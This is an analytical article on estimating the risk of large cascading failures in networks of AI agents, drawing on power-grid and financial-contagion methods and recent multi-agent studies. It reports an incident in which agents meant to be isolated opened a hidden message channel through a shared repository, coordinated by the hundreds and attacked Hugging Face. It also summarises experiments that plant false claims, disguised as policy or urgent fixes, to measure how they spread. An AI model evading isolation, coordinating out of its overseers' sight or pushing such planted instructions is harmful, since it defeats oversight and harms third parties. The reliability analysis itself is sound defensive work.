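# Estimating the risk of large cascading failures in networks of AI systems with unknown dependencies

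## What is being estimated and why plain simulation fails

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. In a blackout, for example, a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those trip in turn. Networks of AI systems can fail in a similar way. Companies now run AI agents, often in groups. An agent is a program in which a language model plans actions and carries them out with software tools. The agents in a group hand work to one another, rely on the same few models and react to the same data. Most failures in such a group stay small. The difficult task is to estimate the probability and cost of the rare large ones when nobody has a complete list of the links along which a failure could spread.

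Most methods for this task come from research on power-grid reliability and on financial contagion, where one bank's default weakens the banks that lent to it. These fields met the problem first because they dealt with large interconnected systems long before networks of AI agents existed. Single failures were common enough to count, but the collapse of a whole system was ruinous and so rare that the records held few examples. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, note that blackouts range from a few megawatts to tens of gigawatts and that their sizes follow a power law, so frequency falls off slowly as size grows and the largest events account for much of the risk. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic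 Risks of Interacting AI*, apply the term to AI agents and describe research on that subject as only beginning.

### The quantities

Suppose an analyst has listed the AI systems of interest and defined what counts as a failure of each, such as going offline or giving a false answer that others act on. A dependency is any link through which the state of one system changes another's chance of failing. The systems and their dependencies make up the network. A trigger is the initial failure, or set of failures, that starts a cascade. A propagation rule then gives the probability that each working system fails at the next step, given which others have already failed. For example, an agent might fail with probability 30% once the agent that supplies its data has failed. The analyst applies the rule repeatedly until no further system fails, then adds up the damage to get the loss, L, for one possible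 course of events.

L is random because both the trigger and the spread are random, and it can be summarised in several ways. The expected loss is the average of L over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Rezaei and colleagues define the risk of a power grid this way, as the sum over all disturbances of probability times severity. The tail probability, P(L ≥ K), is the probability that the loss reaches a high level K. Value at risk is the smallest loss that is exceeded with no more than a chosen probability, such as 1%. Tail value at risk is the average loss within that worst 1% of outcomes, so unlike value at risk, it reflects how severe those outcomes are.

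Take 100 agents, each of which fails on 1% of days, and let L be the number that fail on a given day. Call it a large event when at least 10 fail on the same day. The 1% is a marginal probability: it describes one agent taken alone and leaves open how often several fail together. The simplest assumption is that the failures are independent, so that the failure of one agent carries no information about the others. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, and

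P(L ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(100 − k), summed over k from 10 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. The sum comes to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 8 in 100 million. At that rate one such day comes round in some 36,000 years. The other measures look just as mild. The expected loss is one agent a day, the value at risk at the 1% level is 4 agents, and the tail value at risk is about 4.4.

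The expected loss of one agent a day holds whether or not the agents fail independently. Expected values add even when the events are related, so any pattern of dependency that keeps each agent's failure probability at 1% also keeps the average the same. Dependencies can still change the tail probability, so an operator who watches only the average number of failures per day can miss a large change in the risk of a bad day.

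### Links on the diagram and links missing from it

Dependencies among AI systems come in three kinds. The most visible is messaging, where an agent that has adopted a false figure or a bad goal passes it to another agent, which acts on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

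A shared component links AI systems even if they never communicate. OpenAI reported that in early July 2026, heavy agent activity took down an internal package repository from which its agents installed software. Such an outage affects every agent that needs the repository. A language model that many agents run on is also a shared component, and those agents are likely to share its errors.

The remaining kind runs through a shared environment. Darius and colleagues distinguish direct interaction between agents from interaction through changes in their surroundings, and one of their examples of the latter is training language models on text from the web. If models publish errors there and other models train on them without human correction, quality may decline across all the models even if none ever contacts another. Darius and colleagues reasoned through this scenario but did not measure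 it.

A system diagram shows only the dependencies that its designers know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an important one that OpenAI missed in July 2026. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity test tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents shared a package repository that was not designed to keep users' activity separate. Some agents found traces of others there and began to leave messages, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that its data lack a small part of the activity and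 that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which are often unreliable.

OpenAI dates the channel's first message earlier, to May 12, and says an internal team saw activity on the message board in late May. But the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the board. The repairs that followed happened to wipe it. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations, and by July 8 agents had set up another board.

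A risk model based on the intended design would have had no message links between these agents. Adding the repository to the diagram would not have been enough, because an analyst would most naturally have entered it as a component that might go offline and cause its users to fail, and would have missed that it could also carry messages.

Estimating cascade risk involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance within a known model. Even with the right dependencies and probabilities, we can't know whether a cascade will happen tomorrow, but simulation can estimate how likely it is. The second is ignorance of the model itself, which more runs of a wrong model will not reduce. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, make the same distinction in engineering. They separate uncertainty about the input to a structure, such as a future earthquake, from uncertainty about the structural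 model, which they divide into unknown parameter values and behaviour the model leaves out. For unknown parameters, they recommend putting a probability distribution over the possible values and averaging the final estimate over it.

Such averaging can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 99% sure that the hundred agents are independent, and assigns the remaining 1% to an unlisted link that would raise the probability of a large event to 1 in 1,000 per day. The averaged probability is then about 1 in 100,000 per day, some 130 times the figure for independent agents, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. But an analyst can only assign a weight to an alternative they have thought of, and the people in charge of the response at OpenAI had not thought of the alternative.

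### The cost of plain simulation

Even an analyst with a perfectly correct model faces a problem of cost. Plain simulation, the standard Monte Carlo method, draws n independent runs from the model, counts the runs in which L ≥ K, and divides by n. To see how accurate this is, score each run 1 if it contains a large event and 0 if it does not, and write p for the true tail probability. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores therefore has mean p and standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). The relative error is the standard error divided by the quantity estimated:

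√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

The expected number of large events in n runs is np. A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, which means 10⁸ runs if p = 10⁻⁶. At one minute per run, a single machine would take 190 years. If each of the hundred agents calls a language model only once per run, the simulation also requires ten billion calls.

The allowed error should be a fraction of p, such as 10%, rather than a fixed amount such as one in a thousand. An estimate of one in a million that may be off by one in a thousand is useless for making decisions. *Safe Start* (2026) and similar work therefore count an estimate as good only if it differs from p by at most a small fraction of p. *Safe Start* then arrives at the same formula for the error.

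If p = 10⁻⁶, 100,000 runs are too few. There is about a 90% chance that none of them produces a large event, and the estimate is then zero. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate is at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the true value. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats an estimate of zero as a substantial error, however small the true probability is.

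For the hundred independent agents the exact probabilities are available, so one can see how the cost climbs as the event becomes larger:

| Agents failing on the same day | Probability per day | Average wait | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 7.9% | 13 days | 1,200 |
| at least 5 | 0.34% | 290 days | 29,000 |
| at least 7 | 0.0071% | 39 years | 1.4 million |
| at least 10 | 0.0000076% | 36,000 years | 1.3 billion |

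Plain simulation fails here only because large cascades are rare. Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy does not depend on how many uncertain inputs the model has or how irregular the set of dangerous inputs is, which makes it attractive for a system as messy as a network of AI agents. But nearly all the runs are wasted because they contain no large cascade. Rezaei and colleagues describe the same problem in power grids, where most sampled disturbances cause no blackout. Importance sampling reduces this waste by simulating from an altered distribution in which failures are common and then correcting for the alteration. However, it still estimates the probability under the available model, which lacks some of the network's links.

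### What a clean record is worth

Operators of real systems usually have a short record with no large event in it, which sets only a weak upper limit on p, the probability of such an event per run. The chance of n runs without an event is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero events in n runs therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

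A year without a large event among the hundred agents gives an upper limit of 3/365, or 0.8% per day, which is compatible with three such days in the following year. Lowering that limit to 8 in 100 million, the figure calculated by assuming independence, would take about 39 million days without a large event. Tests of a single model can accumulate trials much faster than one per day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language models on school mathematics problems, gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million for cases with zero failures at an evaluation size of one million. A network of agents that work for hours at a time cannot be run a million times. The limit also holds only while conditions stay the same, so an operator who replaces the underlying model has, strictly speaking, to start counting again.

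How much risk a clean record rules out also depends on the structure of the system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. From these forty results, the paper calculates how many attempts the agent can make in deployment with the probability of completing the whole task still at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the method certifies only 10 attempts from the same results.

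Their guarantee also requires that the success rates measured in tests be upper bounds on the agent's chance of success at every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-step task to show why bounding only the average rate would not be enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 1% of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails when it does not. Testing either step, with a fresh campaign for each test, gives a success rate of 1%. If we assume independence and multiply the two rates, we expect an agent that keeps its progress to complete the task in two attempts in 1 of every 10,000 campaigns. The true figure is 1 in 100, and testing the steps separately cannot reveal the difference, however many tests are run.

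## How a failure spreads from one AI agent to the next

An AI agent can spread an error without crashing or going offline. If it writes a wrong figure into a shared plan, agents that read the plan may build on the figure, and agents that read their work may do the same. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a kind of contagion and give a rule for how it spreads. Their model gives the average spread of an error, but estimating the probability of a very large cascade requires the whole distribution of cascade sizes. A branching process can provide that distribution under simple assumptions.

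### The adoption model

The model is a directed graph in which each agent is a node and an arrow runs from agent j to agent i if i reads j's output. In the matrix A, the entry a_ij is 1 if i reads j's output and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues follow one false statement at a time. An agent has adopted the statement if it asserts or relies on it in its output, but not if it mentions the statement only to reject it.

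Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false statement in round t. Two parameters determine how this probability changes. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent holding the statement passes it to a given reader in one round. The decay rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the statement drops it in one round, by forgetting it, correcting itself or being corrected by an outside check.

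An agent without the error stays free of it only if every attempt to pass it on fails. If these attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of the terms 1 − β·s_j(t) over all agents j that i reads. The update rule is therefore

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π (1 − β·s_j(t))].

The first term is the probability that the agent already had the error and kept it, and the second is the probability that it newly adopts the error. In an example with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, an agent has the error with probability 0.2 and reads two colleagues who each have it with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one colleague passes it on is 1 − (1 − 0.185)² = 0.336. The agent's new probability is 0.975 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.336, or about 0.46. The average of s_i(t) over all agents is the coverage, S(t).

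While the error is still rare, all the s_i are small and their products are negligible. The bracket then reduces to β times the sum of the s_j, and the update becomes linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t),

where s(t) is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix produces lasting growth if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Here that eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the graph, is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. So the error grows if βρ(A) > δ.

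The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how fast the number of routes through the graph grows with each step. If five agents all read one another, each route can continue in four ways at every step, so ρ(A) = 4. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with four workers that do not read each other. A message can go from the hub to any of the four workers, but from a worker it can only return to the hub. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two steps, and ρ(A) = √4 = 2.

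To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. The spectral radii below follow from the layouts, and the other values are from Xie and colleagues or calculated from their results.

| Layout | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
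|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| All read all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Chain with random back-links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.5 | 82% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The fitted curves typically differ from the observed ones by 3 to 7 percentage points, but this is a weak test of the model because each fit adjusts two parameters to four data points. A codeword has no meaning that an agent could check, so the trials measure copying rather than belief. Once every agent in a trial was infected, the procedure counted them as infected in all later rounds, which excludes any later recovery from the data and pushes the estimate of δ towards zero.

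Xie and colleagues then fitted the same model to records of real attacks, in which the attacker planted a harmful instruction. The mean squared error rose to 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

### Where the growth criterion misleads

The criterion fails for the one-way chain, where the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The chain's graph has no loops, so its spectral radius ρ(A) is zero, and βρ(A) cannot exceed δ however infectious the error is.

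The criterion describes lasting growth, but an error in a chain can grow only temporarily. If only the first agent in the chain has the error at the start, the fitted values give an expected 1.9 agents with the error after one round and about 4.7 out of 5 after four. The error eventually dies out, because no agent can reinfect the first one once it drops the error. But with δ = 0.005, the first agent takes 200 rounds on average to drop it, and the job ends after five.

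The criterion can also mislead in the other direction, by indicating growth when an error spreads very little. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, checks them and blocks those it finds false. They tested it on a star of four agents built with LangGraph, a toolkit for assembling agents into teams. The strictest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the fitted δ was 0.00. Since ρ(A) is about 1.7 for this star, βρ(A) is 0.07, and the criterion still indicates growth. But at 7% growth a round, an error takes ten rounds to double, and the final coverage was only 4%, compared with 80% without the filter. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

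For a job of limited length it is safer to add up the contributions of all the routes an error can take. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this. They treat each call to an agent as a separate node, so that an agent called three times appears three times. Feedback loops then unroll into a longer graph without loops. If a matrix W holds the strength of every link, its power W^k holds the combined strength of all routes with k links. No route is longer than some number L, so the total effect is the finite sum

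I + W + W² + … + W^L,

which exists whatever the spectral radius. In a five-agent chain that passes an error along each link once, with probability 0.92, the expected number of agents with the error is 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ = 4.26. That is 85% of the chain. The agents in the codeword trials had several rounds in which to pick up the codeword, which helps to explain their higher coverage.

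To measure the link strengths, Yu and colleagues ran the same question twice, once clean and once with an inserted error, and a judge model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. They used these scores to estimate how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combined these estimates along the workflow to predict the change in the final output. They tested three Qwen models and six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh.

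The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A direct regression from the inserted error to the final output, which ignores the steps in between, reached 0.47. The method's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. The method can therefore help an operator choose the less fragile of two workflows, but Yu and colleagues say that its scores are not probabilities of task failure.

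### From average spread to the distribution of sizes

The adoption model tracks probabilities and averages, so it produces a single curve for average coverage and doesn't show how much coverage varies from run to run. Average coverage of 1% among a hundred agents could mean that one agent is wrong in every run, or that all hundred are wrong in one run out of a hundred.

This kind of variation appears even in very small systems. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues tested six agent frameworks, using teams of three or four agents. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, where four agents work in sequence, it reached 89% of agents on average, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A deviation that large means that in some runs the error reached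 at most two of the four agents.

A branching process gives the full distribution of sizes. It starts with one failure, which directly causes a random number of further failures. Each of those causes its own random number, independently and with the same distribution, and so on until a generation causes none. The average number that one failure directly causes is the branching mean, m. If many agents could each catch the failure with a small probability, the number of direct successors is close to a Poisson distribution. The total number of failures T, including the first, then has the distribution

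P(T = n) = e^(−mn) · (mn)^(n−1) / n!, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with m no greater than 1.

For n = 1 the formula gives e^(−m), the probability that the first failure causes no others. The expected total is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. Summing the formula gives the chance of a large cascade:

| Branching mean | Expected total | No further failure | At least 10 in total | At least 100 in total |
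|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% | 1.7 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 37% | 26% | 8.0% |

When m rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected total number of failures rises fivefold, but the chance of at least 100 failures rises about a billionfold. With one trigger a day, a cascade of at least 100 failures would happen about once in 160 million years at m = 0.5 and about once every two months at m = 0.9.

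Stirling's approximation for n! shows where the difference comes from. For large n,

P(T = n) ≈ (m·e^(1−m))^n / (m·√(2π)·n^(3/2)).

At m = 0.5, the expression m·e^(1−m) equals 0.824, so a cascade with one more failure is at least 17% less likely. At m = 0.9 it equals 0.995, and this factor alone takes about 130 more failures to halve the probability. At m = 1 it equals exactly 1, which leaves only the power n^(−3/2), so cascade sizes follow a power law.

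If each failed agent causes more than one other agent to fail on average (m > 1), some cascades in an unlimited network never stop. With m = 1.5, 58% of triggers start such a cascade. In a real network, a cascade of this kind ends only when there are no agents left to infect.

In the adoption model, an agent keeps the error for about 1/δ rounds and, early on, causes about βρ(A) new adoptions per round. The ratio βρ(A)/δ therefore corresponds to the branching mean m in a graph where this growth can continue. Xie and colleagues use the same ratio as a risk indicator.

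However, the formula treats all agents alike, while a star has two kinds, a hub and workers. When Xie and colleagues planted the error with the hub of the LangGraph team, the infection rate was 100%, compared with 9.7% when they planted it with a worker. In CrewAI, another framework with a hub, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. A single branching mean would not accurately describe errors that start at either the hub or a worker, so the calculation has to treat hubs and workers as separate types.

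### Thresholds and shifting load

In the adoption model, one infected colleague is enough to infect an agent, but some agents fail only when several of their sources fail. For example, suppose an agent takes the majority answer of three colleagues. If each is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. At q = 1% that is 0.03%, so the vote removes almost all of the error, but at q = 60% it is 65%. If further layers of agents vote on fresh sets of three such answers, the error probability rises to 72% and then 80%.

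This kind of rule creates a threshold, in this example at q = 50%. Error rates below it shrink from layer to layer, and rates above it grow. A test that plants one error at a time would show no spread, even if two simultaneous errors could bring down the system. The benefit of voting also depends on the agents' errors being independent, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model.

Failures can also spread when other components take over a failed component's work and some then fail from overload. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, analyse this for power lines. Their network has N identical lines, each with a random amount of spare capacity. One extra line fails at the start and shifts load onto the rest, and every later failure adds load to all the lines still working.

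To find the size of the cascade, sort the lines by spare capacity. At least k lines fail if the weakest cannot carry the initial surge, the second weakest cannot carry the surge after one more failure, and so on up to the k-th. Now suppose that the initial surge is enough to overload θ lines on average and that each later failure is enough to overload exactly one more. Sloothaak and colleagues prove that, when both k and N − k are large,

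P(at least k lines fail) ≈ (2θ/√(2π)) · √(1 − k/N) · k^(−1/2).

With N = 1,000 and θ = 1, the chance that at least 100 lines fail is about 7.6%, and the chance that at least 500 fail is about 2.5%, so a cascade five times as large is still about a third as likely. The factor √(1 − k/N) corrects for the limited number of lines. Without it, the chance of at least 100 failures would be 8.0%, the same as in the branching process at m = 1.

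That agreement is expected, because a branching mean of 1 means that each failure overloads exactly one more line on average. The power law depends on this condition, though Sloothaak and colleagues show that it still holds under small deviations. They also derive the condition for the case where surviving lines share the load of failed lines equally. Let a be the initial load on each line and f the probability density of spare capacity at zero, which measures how common lines with almost no spare capacity are. One failure adds about a/N to the load on each of the N lines and so overloads about a·f of them. Cascade sizes follow a power law if a·f = 1.

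Even then, the power law holds only for cascades that are small compared with the network. As lines fail, fewer remain to share the load, so each failure does more damage than the last. In general, Sloothaak and colleagues guarantee the power law only for cascade sizes k that grow more slowly than √N. If spare capacity is uniformly distributed, the guarantee extends to all k that grow more slowly than N.

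If two networks have the same average spare capacity, the one with more lines close to their limit is nearer to the critical point. The condition does not depend on the average, so an operator who monitors average utilisation would miss this difference.

The same reasoning could apply to AI agents that share a queue of tasks, where the others take over the work of any agent that reaches its usage limit. Agents can cause overload, as the outage of OpenAI's package repository showed. But Sloothaak and colleagues' model describes power lines and leaves out the layout of the network. Applying it to agents would first require measuring how many of them work close to their limits.

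### When later agents correct the error

Language models often notice mistakes in the text they receive, an ability that contagion models largely leave out. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 500 short chains, half with two agents and half with three. The chains covered ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and the agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent saw the original prompt and everything that earlier agents had written. The study tracked unsupported claims that the models produced on their own, not planted errors.

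Jamshidi and colleagues used reference facts and a judge model to score each answer from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so errors shrank on average as the text passed between agents. They also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next: 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% weakened, 21.3% unchanged and 7.3% amplified. Most of the rest disappeared from the text. Some corrections also removed true content, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

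Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The reported averages show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and the Llama model always wrote last in the three-agent chains, so a fall in the score could mean that later agents correct earlier ones or that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims.

Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order of the models, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it came first in the chain and about 0.33 when it came last, so a later position seems to lower the score by about 0.09. Chains that ended with Llama scored about 0.27, and the difference between the models seems to account for the further drop of roughly 0.06. Correction is therefore real but smaller than in the headline figures.

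How an error is worded also affects whether agents stop it. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, rather than as part of an agent's instructions, and checked whether it reached the final product. A plainly worded claim almost never did, except in the framework MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did in 47% of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, depending on the task. In the sixth, CrewAI, it did so in 32% to 52% of runs.

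The adoption probability β is therefore not a fixed property of an agent. Even within the star layout, Xie and colleagues obtained fitted values of 0.67 with the codeword, 0.47 with real attacks in LangGraph, and 0.22 with real attacks in CrewAI.

Yu and colleagues gave the same error either to one agent or to every agent that reads the shared task description, using questions that require facts from several documents. They tested three models and averaged each model's loss of accuracy over the six workflows. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the shared description. Tests with one faulty agent therefore understate the damage from a fault that all the agents receive. The gap does not prove that the agents have a threshold, because several small separate effects could add up to the larger figure.

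More accurate models were not necessarily more robust to errors. The largest of the three had the highest accuracy on clean questions in every workflow, but its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when the error was in the shared description. The drop also varied widely by workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback rounds.

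### From five agents to a thousand

The probability of a large cascade is the chance of a trigger multiplied by the chance that the failure then spreads. Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues insert the error in every run, so their results cover only the spread and do not show how often such errors arise in ordinary use. Jamshidi and colleagues study errors that arise naturally, but their averages do not show how often a false claim survives a whole chain.

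The number of runs also limits what such tests can establish. Xie and colleagues made 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and attack. In LangChain, a plainly worded claim in a data-analysis task reached the final product in none of the 60 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The 60 runs consist of 20 tasks run three times each, so they provide somewhat less information than 60 independent trials would.

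A harder problem is that infection saturates in small teams. With the fitted values for five agents who all read one another, the ratio βρ(A)/δ is about 59, far above the critical value of 1. But each agent has only four others to infect, so the result looks much the same whether the ratio is 5 or 59. In a large network where errors usually stay contained, the branching mean is below 1, and the chance of a big cascade depends on exactly how far below. A threefold range in β, like the one for the star networks, is too wide to estimate that chance, because less than a doubling of the branching mean changes the frequency of big cascades from once in 160 million years to once in two months.

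Small experiments are more useful for finding weak points. They can identify the agents whose errors spread furthest and rank workflows by fragility. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled the function of selected agents, then restored the instructions of at most one. When they used their model to choose that agent, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

To estimate the probability of large cascades in a network of a thousand agents from such measurements, an analyst has to assume that links behave as they did in the small network and that they pass on errors independently of each other. The second assumption is less plausible, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same false notice will often both accept it or both reject it. They may also make the same mistake without exchanging messages.

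## How shared components make separate systems fail together

A common cause is a single event that makes several systems fail at once, such as the failure of a component that many agents need. Unlike in a cascade, the systems do not pass the failure to one another. A common cause can still start a cascade, and fifty agents failing together are a far more dangerous trigger than one.

AI agents in a network can fail together for many reasons. One is an outage at a package repository, as happened at OpenAI, or at a cloud provider that hosts many agents. A base model seldom stops working altogether, but a flaw in it can cause every agent built on it to misread the same kind of input. Shared training data can introduce the same flaw into several companies' models. Agents that share a decision rule, such as "sell if the price falls by 5%", may all act at the same moment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*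 (Ghanem, 2026) lists such overlaps for AI systems that write, defend and test software. Buying from a different vendor removes only some of them, because vendors typically train on overlapping public data.

### A hidden component among the hundred agents

A simple model of a common cause separates the days on which the shared component fails from the days on which it works. If it fails with probability ε, then

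P(L ≥ K) = ε · P(L ≥ K | component fails) + (1 − ε) · P(L ≥ K | component works).

The agents' failures follow a mixture of two distributions, one for each state of the shared component. Within each distribution, the failures that the component doesn't cause are independent across agents, so all the dependence between agents comes from the component's state.

Take the hundred agents again, each of which fails on 1% of days. Suppose that 50 of them need a component that nobody has listed, and that it fails on 1 day in 10,000 and takes all 50 down. Each agent's total failure rate is still 1%, so the 50 dependent agents must have slightly fewer private failures. If q is the probability that one of them fails while the component works,

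0.0001 + 0.9999 · q = 0.01, which gives q ≈ 0.0099.

When the component fails, at least 10 failures are certain. When it works, 10 or more private failures have a probability of about 7.3 × 10⁻⁸. Therefore

P(L ≥ 10) = 0.0001 · 1 + 0.9999 · 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0001.

The probability of a large event is 1 in 10,000, about 1,300 times the probability for independent agents. The average wait for a large event falls from 36,000 years to 27 years.

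The change is hard to detect from the correlation between two dependent agents. Both fail with probability 0.0001 + 0.9999 · q² ≈ 0.000198, compared with 0.01² = 0.0001 if they were independent. The difference, 0.000098, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single agent's failures, 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099, gives a correlation of about 0.01, which most analysts would dismiss as noise.

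The summary measures of loss barely change either. The expected loss is still one agent a day, and the value at risk at the 1% level is still 4 agents. The tail value at risk rises only from 4.4 to 4.9, because the component fails on just one in a hundred of the worst 1% of days. Past records also give little warning, since 96% of one-year records and 69% of ten-year records would contain no failure of the component.

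A measured correlation also leaves the size of the tail open. Suppose that instead of the hidden component there are difficult days, perhaps because of unusual input data. On 10% of days each of the 50 agents fails with probability 4%, and on the other days with probability 0.67%. Each agent again fails on 1% of days overall, and the correlation between two of them is again 0.01, but large failures are much rarer:

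| | Independent agents | Hidden component | Difficult days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two of the 50 agents | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| At least 10 failures | 1 day in 13 million | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 52,000 |
| At least 50 failures | practically never | 1 day in 10,000 | practically never |

An analyst who knows only the failure rates and the correlations therefore cannot tell whether half the network might fail at once. Neither mixture is the worst case that the failure rates allow, which the later section on unknown dependencies covers.

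### Errors that models share

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently by having 27 programmers separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

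In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed 200 acceptance tests. They ran these 48 on the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

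The excess looks moderate partly because it counts an input the same way whether two programs failed on it or twenty. Ron and colleagues also tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the 115 expected coincidences would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of programs. Each group contains three pairs, so it would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs. Voting therefore cut failures to about a third of a single program's, rather than the roughly one-thousandth expected under independence.

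The failures were also concentrated in 5,452 of the groups, which failed on an average of 416 inputs each, nearly all of the 429. The other 11,844 groups never failed. About 18 programs with the same defect would produce a similar result, since 5,406 groups would contain at least two of them. Ron and colleagues trace the failures to a few recurring kinds of bug, many of them in hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The bugs appear across different agents and programming languages, so the shared specification acted as a common cause here. Acceptance tests offer little protection, because a defect that shows up on 416 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

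Errors also overlap when models simply answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Averaged across pairs of models, when both answered a HELM question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

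In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 7 to 8 percentage points more agreement on errors, and so was sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An undisclosed shared component could produce such a result.

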